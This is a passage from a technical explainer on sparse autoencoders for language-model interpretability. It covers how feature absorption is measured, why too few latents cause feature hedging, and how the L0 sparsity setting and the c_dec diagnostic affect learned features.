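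The contribution of latent i is zᵢ(Dᵢ · p), where zᵢ is its value, Dᵢ its decoder direction and p the probe's direction, both with length 1. Let M be the sum of the contributions of the main latents, and let A be the sum of all positive contributions from other latents. The score for a word is

A / (A + M),

provided that the probe classifies the word correctly and that M is smaller than x · p, the amount of the probe's direction in the activation itself. If M is not smaller, the main latents already account for the whole feature and the score is 0. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

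Here is an invented example with four words, each with x · p = 10:

| Word | M (main latent) | A (other latents) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stone" | 10 | 0.5 | 0, because M is not below 10 |
| "still" | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| "small" | 6 | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| "short" | 0 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |

The average is 1.33/4, or about 0.33. The original absorption rate could count only "short", which gives 0.25 at most.

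The formula has two more thresholds, a minimum share for the absorbing latents and a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, but their default values of 0 and −1 exclude nothing. With these defaults, every latent outside the main group counts if it makes any positive contribution.

Unlike the original method, which undercounts absorption, the SAEBench score can overcount it by including noise. Suppose that x · p is 8.1, the main latent contributes 8, and 40 unrelated latents also fire. Because directions overlap in superposition, 20 of them contribute 0.1 each and the other 20 contribute −0.1 each, for a total of zero. The score includes only the positive contributions, so A = 2 and the score is 2/10, or 0.2, although no latent has absorbed the feature.

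SAEBench reports this average together with a stricter number. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which applies the benchmark to a new SAE design, calls the average the mean absorption fraction and the stricter number the full absorption rate, which is the share of words that show absorption in its extreme form. Papers differ in whether higher or lower values are better. Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score, so higher is better. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) also treat higher values as better in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. Other work reports the score itself, so lower is better.

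### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and SAEs with lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Both trends are consistent with sparsity causing absorption. A narrow SAE may also have no latent for "short" that could absorb "starts with S". Changing either setting did not eliminate absorption within the range that Gemma Scope covers.

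To check whether absorption was limited to Gemma or to JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on the early layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in all three groups, but the researchers trained too few SAEs to compare the designs.

Karvonen and colleagues compared absorption in seven SAE designs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The plain L1 design had the worst absorption scores. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in matryoshka SAEs, and a higher L0 reduced it. They trained all their SAEs on the same amount of data, so the wider ones had less data per latent, which could explain part of the effect of width. Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

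More recent figures come from a study of pruning, the removal of weights from a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Before pruning anything, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, ran SAEBench on publicly available SAEs for several models:

| Model and layers | Mean absorption fraction | Full absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 0–8 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
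| Gemma 2 2B, layers 9–17 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 18–25 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average over layers | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Mistral 7B, average over three layers | 0.429 | 0.415 |

Gemma 2 2B has its highest values in the late layers, which the original method could not measure. This supports the expectation that absorption continues there, though the values are not based on ablation. In those layers, the full rate is higher than the mean fraction. This could not happen if every fully absorbed word scored 1 in the formula above and both numbers covered the same words, so the two numbers must use different conditions or different samples.

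Mistral's values are four to six times those of Gemma 2 9B. Model size can't explain the gap, since Mistral is smaller. Different groups built the two models' SAEs, and Gupte and colleagues advise caution because Mistral had usable SAEs for only three layers. The safest conclusion is that absorption affects a noticeable minority of words in Gemma Scope SAEs and can be far more common in others.

The test may not work at all on small models. SAEBench warns that its absorption test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters, and Gupte and colleagues left out Pythia-70M because it yielded too few detectable first-letter features. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to the model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling.

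### What the first-letter test can establish

Later papers that reuse the test have added more hand-set cutoffs. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, keeps the 0.03 threshold for splitting and adds a rule that a latent represents a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. Such a rule avoids counting misses on words that a latent never tracked, but it also means absorption rates from different papers may not be comparable.

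A larger limitation is the reliance on one task, spelling. Spelling is convenient because its labels are exact, but it is also close to the worst case for absorption. A word like "short" always starts with S, and SAEs often have latents for individual words. Many concepts that researchers care about, such as deception, probably have looser hierarchies, and the toy models showed less absorption when the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent. Absorption may therefore be less common for other concepts than for spelling.

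The test also counts each vocabulary item once, however often it appears in text. If common words are more likely to have their own latents, the share of running text that absorption affects could be higher than the measured rate.

Tests on other concepts don't always measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues' *HiPACE* studies families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but uses "absorption" differently. Its metric compares the decoder directions that best match parent and child concepts, not the inputs on which latents fire, so it doesn't measure how often a latent for "fruit" would miss "pear".

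Both versions of the first-letter test also assume that "starts with S" is one feature with one direction. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that it took 14 directions to capture 90% of the variation in GPT-2's activations on prompts about time, and 33 on prompts about geography. Some of that variation presumably comes from the prompts rather than the concepts. But if a letter occupied several directions, a single probe would capture only part of it.

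Even if S words share a single direction, the model might not represent the letter separately from the word. It might store "short" as one direction that already has a component along the shared direction. A probe would still find the shared direction, and ablating latent 1085 would still harm the model's spelling. But the latent would match the model's own representation of "short" and would have absorbed nothing. These two cases are hard to distinguish using the activations, because "short" always contains its S, and a sum of two directions that always appear together looks the same as one direction.

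Two results give some evidence for a shared feature. The SAE learned latent 6510 without labels, so a common direction was useful for reconstructing many S words, and the second ablation shows that the model also relies on this direction for "short". Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoid the question by defining a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, "starts with S, except short" is as much a concept as "starts with S", and latent 6510 is wrong only relative to the human category. Either way, a researcher who uses the latent to find S words will miss "short".

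## Why a dictionary with too few latents produces hedging

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". On the token "short", if the latent adds exactly the "starts with S" direction, the reconstruction misses the whole "short" direction. Tilting the latent's direction slightly toward "short" reduces this error, but it also adds a little of "short" to the reconstructions of "stone" and "still".

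In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues report that hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the features and the features are correlated. A latent that mixes correlated features adds a small error on many activations but avoids part of a large error on a few, much as a hedged bet limits the worst loss. The reconstruction loss causes this mixing, unlike absorption, which comes from sparsity pressure. However, allowing too few latents to be active at once can have the same effect as having too few latents.

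Both conditions probably hold for every SAE trained on a language model, since even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss some features and nearly every feature is presumably correlated with another. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect hedging to be the norm. They first studied it in the smallest setting where it can occur.

### One latent and two features

They built activations from two features at right angles in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present, and trained an SAE with a single latent on them. Feature 1 was present on 25% of activations. Ideally the latent would learn feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Four runs differed in how often feature 2 occurred with and without feature 1:

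| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | feature 1 | nothing to correct |
| Parent and child | 20% | never | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | no |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
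| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | no |

With independent features, the latent's encoder and decoder were both correct, but the decoder bias was wrong. It pointed along feature 2 with length 0.2, although the data had no constant offset. A bias of length b in that direction gives an average squared error of 0.2(1 − b)² + 0.8b². The error is lowest at b = 0.2, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 when there is no bias. Chanin and colleagues compare the decoder bias to a latent for a feature that is always present and is therefore a parent of every other feature.

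In the parent–child run, the latent's cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty does not remove this mixture. Feature 2 occurs only where the latent already fires, so an encoder that also responds to it adds no firings.

The L1 penalty can help only when features are positively correlated without a hierarchy. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the latent mixed the two features, and with 0.1 it learned feature 1 alone. Here feature 2 occurs without feature 1 on 7.5% of activations (10% of the remaining 75%). A latent that responds to feature 2 can also fire on those activations, and the penalty increases the loss when it does. This prevents mixing only if the penalty is high enough and the correlation is low enough.

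The decoder bias can explain why the anti-correlated run produced a negative component. When feature 1 is absent, feature 2 is present 20% of the time, so the best bias contains about 0.2 of feature 2's direction. When feature 1 is present, feature 2 is present only 10% of the time, so this bias is too large and a latent that subtracts some of feature 2 reduces the error. Increasing the L1 penalty doesn't help, because a negative component in the encoder never makes the latent fire more often.

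As a control, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with two latents on the positively correlated and the anti-correlated data. Both SAEs learned both features perfectly, even at the low L1 coefficient that had allowed hedging before. The correlations were the same, so the hedging had depended on the missing latent. When the features are a parent and child, a second latent leads to absorption instead of hedging.

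### Why squared error favors a mixture

A short calculation gives the amount of mixing in the parent–child case. Take one latent with no biases that uses the same direction w in its encoder and decoder. Let d₁ and d₂ be the directions of the two features, at right angles and of length 1, and let θ be the angle by which the latent tilts from feature 1 toward feature 2:

w = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

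The latent takes the value w · x, and the reconstruction is (w · x)w. Since this is the projection of x onto w, the squared error is ‖x‖² − (w · x)². Two kinds of activation matter:

- If feature 1 is present alone, x = d₁ and the error is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ.
- If both are present, x = d₁ + d₂ and the error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ.

As in the absorption proof, let p₁₀ be the probability of feature 1 alone and p₁₁ the probability of both. The average error is

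p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ).

For a small tilt, measured in radians, the added error is about p₁₀θ² and the saving is about 2p₁₁θ. A square is much smaller than the number itself when the number is close to zero, so some tilt always lowers the loss, provided the two features ever occur together. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best angle:

tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀

In one example, Chanin and colleagues used p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.1, which give tan 2θ = 0.67 and a θ of about 17°.

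| Activation | Probability | Squared error with no tilt | Squared error at 17° |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| both features | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| average, including empty activations | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The correct direction reconstructs three quarters of the nonempty activations perfectly but still has a higher loss than the hedged direction. Swapping the probabilities, so that the child accompanies the parent most of the time, moves the best angle to about 40°, close to the 45° of an equal mixture. The error at that angle is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the correct direction.

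Chanin and colleagues checked whether sparsity plays any role by calculating the loss for mixtures ranging from pure feature 1 to pure feature 2, with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1. The minimum lay between the two features every time, and the penalty did not shift it. By the formulas above, a coefficient of 0.1 would move the 17° solution by less than 0.2°.

The same result follows from a standard fact about linear autoencoders. The average squared error of the latent is the average of ‖x‖² minus wᵀMw, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the data. In the coordinates d₁ and d₂,

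M = [0.4 0.1; 0.1 0.1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The diagonal holds the probability of each feature and the other two entries hold the probability of both. The best w is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, here 0.43, and the remaining error is 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, prove this for a single linear unit and any distribution of data. Setting negative scores to zero doesn't affect the example, since the best latent has no negative scores on these activations.

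Conde Mendes and colleagues also point out that a separate encoder and decoder could do no better than a shared direction. Forcing the two to be equal, which prevents absorption in the L1 toy model, therefore does not fix hedging. Hedging mixes the correlated feature into both directions, so a latent could hedge heavily and still have a cosine similarity of 1 between its encoder and decoder directions. In *HiPACE*, however, Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between these directions, and they dismiss it as an explanation of their results because the median cosine similarity was 0.94 in the Pythia-160M latents they examined.

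Networks can also merge features in this way. In their toy models of superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three pairs, where the members of a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were very sparse, the network stored all six, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into one direction, (a + b)/√2, which is the 45° mixture. One latent per pair would be correct for an SAE trained on a network that had merged them, because the activations no longer contain the two features separately. Hedging occurs when the SAE merges features that the network represents separately.

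### What a decoder bias changes

The calculation so far cannot explain the other toy runs. The probability that both features are present is never negative, so without a bias the latent would always include a positive amount of feature 2, even if the features were independent or anti-correlated.

Real SAEs have a decoder bias. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that a linear autoencoder with biases is equivalent to one without biases trained on data from which the mean has been subtracted. The covariance matrix then replaces M. Its off-diagonal entry is

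c = P(both) − P(feature 1) × P(feature 2),

which is zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for anti-correlated ones. With v₁ and v₂ for the variances of the two features, the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂). As long as feature 1 has the larger variance, the sign of the mixing follows the sign of the correlation.

For the probabilities in the four toy runs, the linear calculation gives these angles:

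| Relation | Tilt toward feature 2, no bias | Tilt toward feature 2, with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31.7° | 0° |
| Parent and child | 13.3° | 14.1° |
| Positively correlated | 19.3° | 12.8° |
| Anti-correlated | 16.8° | −20.5° |

The trained SAEs match the sign in the last column in every run. The size also matches in the parent–child run, where a tilt of 14.1° makes the similarity with feature 2 one quarter of the similarity with feature 1. For independent features, the bias is also as expected. After the latent accounts for feature 1, the remaining mean is 0.2 times the direction of feature 2.

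The linear model lets latents take negative values, which an SAE's latents can't, so the size of the anti-correlated tilt in particular may be misleading. The model also has no threshold below which a latent outputs zero, so it can't show how an L1 penalty removes hedging between positively correlated features.

Reconstruction loss constrains individual directions even less with several latents than with one. Kunin and colleagues explain that a linear autoencoder trained only on reconstruction finds the space spanned by the main directions of variation but not the directions themselves, because the encoder can mix its latents in any invertible way and the decoder can undo the mixing. In an SAE, the nonlinearity and the sparsity pressure must determine each latent's direction.

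To estimate the effect of many features lacking a latent, suppose instead that a latent fires with value 1 exactly when its own feature is present. The best decoder direction is the average activation when the latent fires minus the average when it doesn't. Each missing feature appears in this difference with a coefficient equal to its probability when the latent fires minus its probability when it doesn't. If the latent's feature has 100 missing children, each present in 1% of its cases, every child contributes 0.01. With the children's directions at right angles to one another, these contributions add up to a vector of length 0.1, which tilts the decoder direction by about 6°. A single missing child present in half the cases contributes 0.5, which tilts it by about 27°.

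Many rare missing features would look like a little noise in the latent, which is how Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to appear in language models. A common missing feature would distort the latent more, but training presumably gives common features a latent first.

### Measuring hedging by adding latents

Researchers can't measure the tilt directly in a language model, but the theory makes a prediction about what happens when an SAE gets more latents. If a new latent takes over a feature that old latents had partly mixed in, the old latents should lose that component, so their directions should move along the new latent's direction. Chanin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the hedging degree:

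1. Train an SAE with L latents.
2. Make a copy and add N new latents with random directions. They used N = 64.
3. Continue training the original and the extended SAE on the same data. Any systematic difference between them should then come from the added latents.
4. Scale all decoder directions to length 1. For each of the L old latents, subtract its direction in the original SAE from its direction in the extended one. Call the difference δᵢ.
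5. Project δᵢ onto the space spanned by the N new decoder directions and take the length of the result. Subtract the length of its projection onto a space spanned by N random directions.
6. Average over the L old latents.

In symbols,

h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖),

where P_new and P_rand are the two projections. The random directions are needed because any movement has some component in any space. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 64 random directions capture about √(64/2304), or one sixth, of the length of an arbitrary vector. A positive h means that the old latents moved along the new ones more than chance would predict.

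For example, suppose an old latent's direction, with features 1 and 2 as coordinates, is (0.96, 0.28) in the original SAE and (1, 0) in the extended one. Then δ = (0.04, −0.28). If one new latent points along feature 2 and the other 63 are orthogonal to both features, the projection has length 0.28. The random projection has length about 0.05, so the old latent contributes about 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 to the average.

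The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes the encoder of a parent's latent but not its decoder. Chanin and colleagues conclude that any change in the old decoder directions must come from hedging.

That conclusion seems too strong, because feature splitting could also move a decoder direction. If a latent covers a family of similar cases and a new latent takes over some of them, the average of the remaining cases shifts away from the new latent, whether or not the old latent had mixed two distinct features. Absorption can also lower the score indirectly, even when the amount of hedging is the same. If the new latent in the example were for a child feature and had absorbed the parent, its direction would be (0.71, 0.71), and the projection would have length 0.17 instead of 0.28.

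### Results by width, L0 and design

The main experiments used L1 and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with some on Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Each SAE trained on 250 million tokens before the extension and another 250 million after it.

Width had by far the largest effect on the hedging degree. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell steeply as width increased. It was especially high at 4,096 latents and below, and it stayed above zero in every SAE. The narrow widths matter in practice because the inner groups of a matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries of this kind.

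The hedging degree falls with width, as the theory predicts, but the steepness of the fall is hard to interpret. The score measures how much mixing 64 more latents would remove, not the total amount of mixing, and it is averaged over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the wide SAE, the new latents can reduce mixing in only a small share of the old ones, so the score could fall with width even if latents in wide SAEs hedged just as much as those in narrow ones.

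The hedging degree also depends on N. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, it rose with N until about 250. Chanin and colleagues chose 64 because it is small relative to the number of dimensions but large enough to average out the peculiarities of individual latents. A hedging degree is meaningful only when compared with others measured at the same N.

L0 affected hedging much less than width did. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only very low ones seemed to increase hedging, and only in BatchTopK SAEs. The choice of layer also made little difference.

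BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty reduces hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. This is plausible, but the BatchTopK SAEs also trained with a learning rate about four times that of the L1 SAEs, and their L0 was usually 25 rather than about 50. The random baseline corrects for undirected movement, but not for a difference in how quickly the old latents adjust to the new ones.

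### The CSS latent

To see what hedging looks like in a single latent, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an L1 SAE of width 8,192 on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. The new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, the style sheets that set a web page's appearance.

They then looked for the old latent that had lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. It was latent 3094, which responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page. Pages most often use "rel" to link style sheets, but they can also use it for other files, such as a manifest. The CSS feature is thus close to a child of the "rel" feature. Before the extension, the "rel" latent apparently contained some of the CSS direction, so it would have added a trace of "style sheet" to the reconstruction even when the linked file was something else.

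The pair fits the theory well, and nobody chose it in advance for its meaning. But it is the most extreme case among 8,192 latents after a single extension, and the interpretation of both latents is based on reading the examples that activate them most strongly. The pair illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large or common such mixtures are.

### Cost, scale and synthetic checks

Calculating the hedging degree takes a lot of compute because every score requires further training of two SAEs, so a published SAE's weights alone aren't enough. With a high L1 penalty, most of the added latents died soon after the extension, so Chanin and colleagues had to lower the penalty temporarily and raise it again, which further disturbed the latents they wanted to compare. To limit compute, they tested no SAE wider than about 65,000 latents and no model larger than about 2 billion parameters.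 SAEs with millions of latents might hedge less, but larger models may also have more features to represent.

Synthetic data make retraining unnecessary. For the 16,384 features of *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features lack a latent of their own. They chose this mismatch deliberately, because they expect that SAEs on language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They argue that a good training method should still recover features cleanly in that case.

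Strengthening the random correlations between features at a fixed L0 of 25 improved reconstruction in every design except matryoshka SAEs, an exception attributed to dead latents. The latents' average F1 score against the true features fell slightly. Hedging would produce this combination, because correlations let one latent reconstruct parts of several features while tracking each less well. The effect was small, and the match between latent and feature directions showed no clear trend.

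Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that the effects of superposition and hierarchy masked the effect of the random correlations. The small effect of these correlations does not put a limit on total hedging, because about two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, which can cause hedging even when the random correlations are set to zero.

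## How the sparsity setting affects both distortions

Sparsity pressure causes absorption and compound latents such as "red triangle", but it does not cause hedging. An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features even when the sparsity penalty is zero, and an L1 penalty can sometimes prevent the mixing. Shi and colleagues likewise trace absorption to the sparsity penalty and hedging to the reconstruction loss. However, researchers often attribute most flaws in an SAE's dictionary to sparsity pressure. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes to sparsity both the splitting of broad concepts and the merging of concepts that often occur together.

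A strict limit on L0 can still contribute to hedging indirectly, because it can prevent the SAE from using all the latents it needs, even if every feature has its own latent.

### Training below the true L0

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between simpler explanations and better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether some values of L0 are incorrect. They used synthetic data with a known true L0, the average number of features present per activation.

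The smallest model had five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four features, which were not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, a fractional value that is possible because BatchTopK limits only the average over a batch. This SAE started from the correct solution, so a wrong result could not come from a failure to find it. Training still moved the SAE away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but none of one another. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

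The mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared three settings:

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
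| 5 | every latent mixed correlated features, and latents for common features were the worst |
| 11 | every latent matched a true feature |
| 18 | many latents were correct, but others mixed features |

The mixtures at an L0 of 18 have a different cause. When more latents can fire than there are features present, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well, so the loss no longer identifies the correct one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about a similar model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, reports no systematic hedging at an L0 of 6 or 8, although most latents were wrong at 8. In that model, setting L0 too high damaged the latents for rare features most.

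### Why the loss favors mixing

In the 50-feature model, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a ground-truth SAE, with the correct directions in its encoder and decoder, and its error at the same L0 was 4.88. Part of the difference may come from the biases, which training could adjust but which were fixed at zero in the ground-truth SAE. The five-feature run is stronger evidence because training could have adjusted the biases and kept the correct directions, but it changed the directions as well.

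Two theorems explain the change. Both assume orthogonal features, no biases, and latents that use the same direction in the encoder and decoder.

- With two features, two latents and only one latent allowed to fire, the correct dictionary does not have the lowest expected error if the features sometimes occur together.
- With any number of features, as many latents and a TopK limit, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if some activations contain more features than the limit allows. A small change to one latent then lowers the error, so gradient-based training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

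Suppose that two features have strength 1 when present. Each occurs alone on 30% of activations, both occur on 20%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Only one latent may fire. The correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.20. Now tilt the latent for feature 1 by about 27° toward feature 2:

| Features present | Probability | Error with correct latents | Error after the tilt |
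|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| feature 2 only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| average, including empty activations | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The tilt halves the error. As with a single latent, some tilt always helps.

The example also shows limits of the theorems. The correct dictionary loses even though the average number of features present is exactly 1, the same as the number of latents that may fire. Under TopK, setting k to the average true L0 is therefore not enough if some activations contain more features than others. A BatchTopK SAE could avoid this particular problem by using the free slots from activations with no features for activations with both.

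The calculation can also get the sign of the mixing wrong. The two features in the example are slightly anti-correlated, since they occur together less than the 25% of the time expected of independent features, but the calculation still favors a positive mixture. Trained SAEs mix in a negative amount of an anti-correlated feature and none of an uncorrelated one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their argument covers the negative case, but the error in their proof is always in the positive direction because feature strengths are positive. The missing decoder bias probably explains the mismatch, as it did in the single-latent calculation. The theorems show that the loss pushes the dictionary away from the correct solution, but they don't reliably predict which mixture it will learn.

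A hard limit can also produce absorption. In one example from the proof, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of activations, both features occur on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Hedging, which mixes some of feature 2 into the latent for feature 1, lowers the error from 0.4 to about 0.15. Absorption removes the error completely, as in the earlier example with tied weights, because feature 2 is a child of feature 1. The same limit and loss can thus lead to either distortion, depending on which latent changes.

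### Misleading comparisons and lasting damage

Papers that introduce SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the design with the lowest curve as the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their toy model, comparing trained SAEs with the ground-truth SAE. Below the true L0, the trained SAEs had lower error, even at settings where their latents barely resembled the features. A researcher who relied on the plot would therefore choose an SAE whose latents mix features over one whose latents match them exactly.

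Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, so it is hard to tell how much of a design's advantage on such a plot comes from mixing. An SAE with lower error at the same L0 may have found better features, or it may have exploited correlations more effectively.

An SAE can exploit overlap between features as well as correlations between them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains of the activation. They had the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but matched the true features poorly. When the same features had to fit into fewer dimensions, and so overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but matched the features less well.

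Setting L0 too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model with a starting L0 of either 2 or 20. They moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and kept it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

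Their explanation is that the mixtures give a lower loss than the correct solution while L0 is too low, which leaves the SAE in a local minimum that is hard to escape. The wrong solutions at a high L0 have no comparable advantage. Longer training at the correct L0 might repair more of the damage, since 5,000 steps is only a sixth of the run. Still, the result supports starting with many active latents and reducing their number.

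### Detecting a wrong L0 from the decoder

Because the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed a diagnostic that needs only the SAE's decoder. If many latents mix in the same feature, their decoder directions should become more alike. The diagnostic, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

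Suppose two latents represent features at right angles, and each latent also takes in some of a third feature, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that feature. The similarity between the two latents then rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The absolute value of this similarity matters because the similarity is negative when one latent contains a positive amount of the shared feature and the other a negative amount.

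To use the diagnostic, researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the one with the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions and so could not all be at right angles to each other.

The best L0 also depends on width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same 50 features. The 25 most common features have a combined L0 of 7.6, and c_dec was lowest near that value, not near 11. The latents were also cleanest there, but they still contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent. Tuning L0 therefore can't remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

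The reasoning behind c_dec has gaps. If only one latent mixes in a feature that no other latent contains, the average cosine similarity doesn't change. Absorption can also raise c_dec without any hedging. If all feature directions are orthogonal, two latents for different children that each fully absorb the same parent have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Related concepts may also have similar directions in the language model itself, in which case a correct dictionary would not have the lowest possible c_dec.

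### An elbow near 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. They compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a labeled concept from a small number of latents.

On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum as L0 varied, as in the toy model. On Gemma, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the values where c_dec rose sharply, and probing performance also peaked there. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and closer to 250–300 for JumpReLU.

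These values are well above those of most published SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, and found that most had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This is plausible for SAEs like those they trained, but published SAEs vary in width, layer and model, and narrower SAEs should have a lower ideal L0.

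The agreement between c_dec and probing is the main evidence that the elbow is meaningful in a language model. The probing tasks are a fairly good standard. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rates SAEBench's probing test as the most reliable of six evaluations, and repeating it on the same SAE with different random seeds changed the score by only about 0.2%. But the test distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design, so it may not locate an exact optimum among SAEs with similar L0 values.

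Other tests give better results at a lower L0. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents had their highest average F1 at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. Those scores are for single latents, whereas the probing results for layer 12 used 16 latents per task. A classifier with 16 latents can combine several that each cover part of a concept, so it may do better at a setting that makes individual latents less precise.

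Synthetic data show a similar conflict. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has a true L0 of 34, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. None of the SAEs came close to a perfect F1 at any L0 from 15 to 45. Shi and colleagues point out that, on this synthetic model, the L0 that gives the best decoder directions differs from the one at which latents fire most accurately. An imperfect SAE may therefore have no single correct L0, even when the true number of features per activation is known.

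Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests when available. It could be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labeled concepts to probe for. Its main practical drawback is that it requires training many SAEs.

They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training by following c_dec downward from a high starting value. This worked in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models, because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat around the best value. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes another approach, which adds the reconstruction losses at an L0 that is too low and one that is too high. With a suitable weighting, the SAE recovered all 20 features in the toy model.

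### When one L0 is both too low and too high

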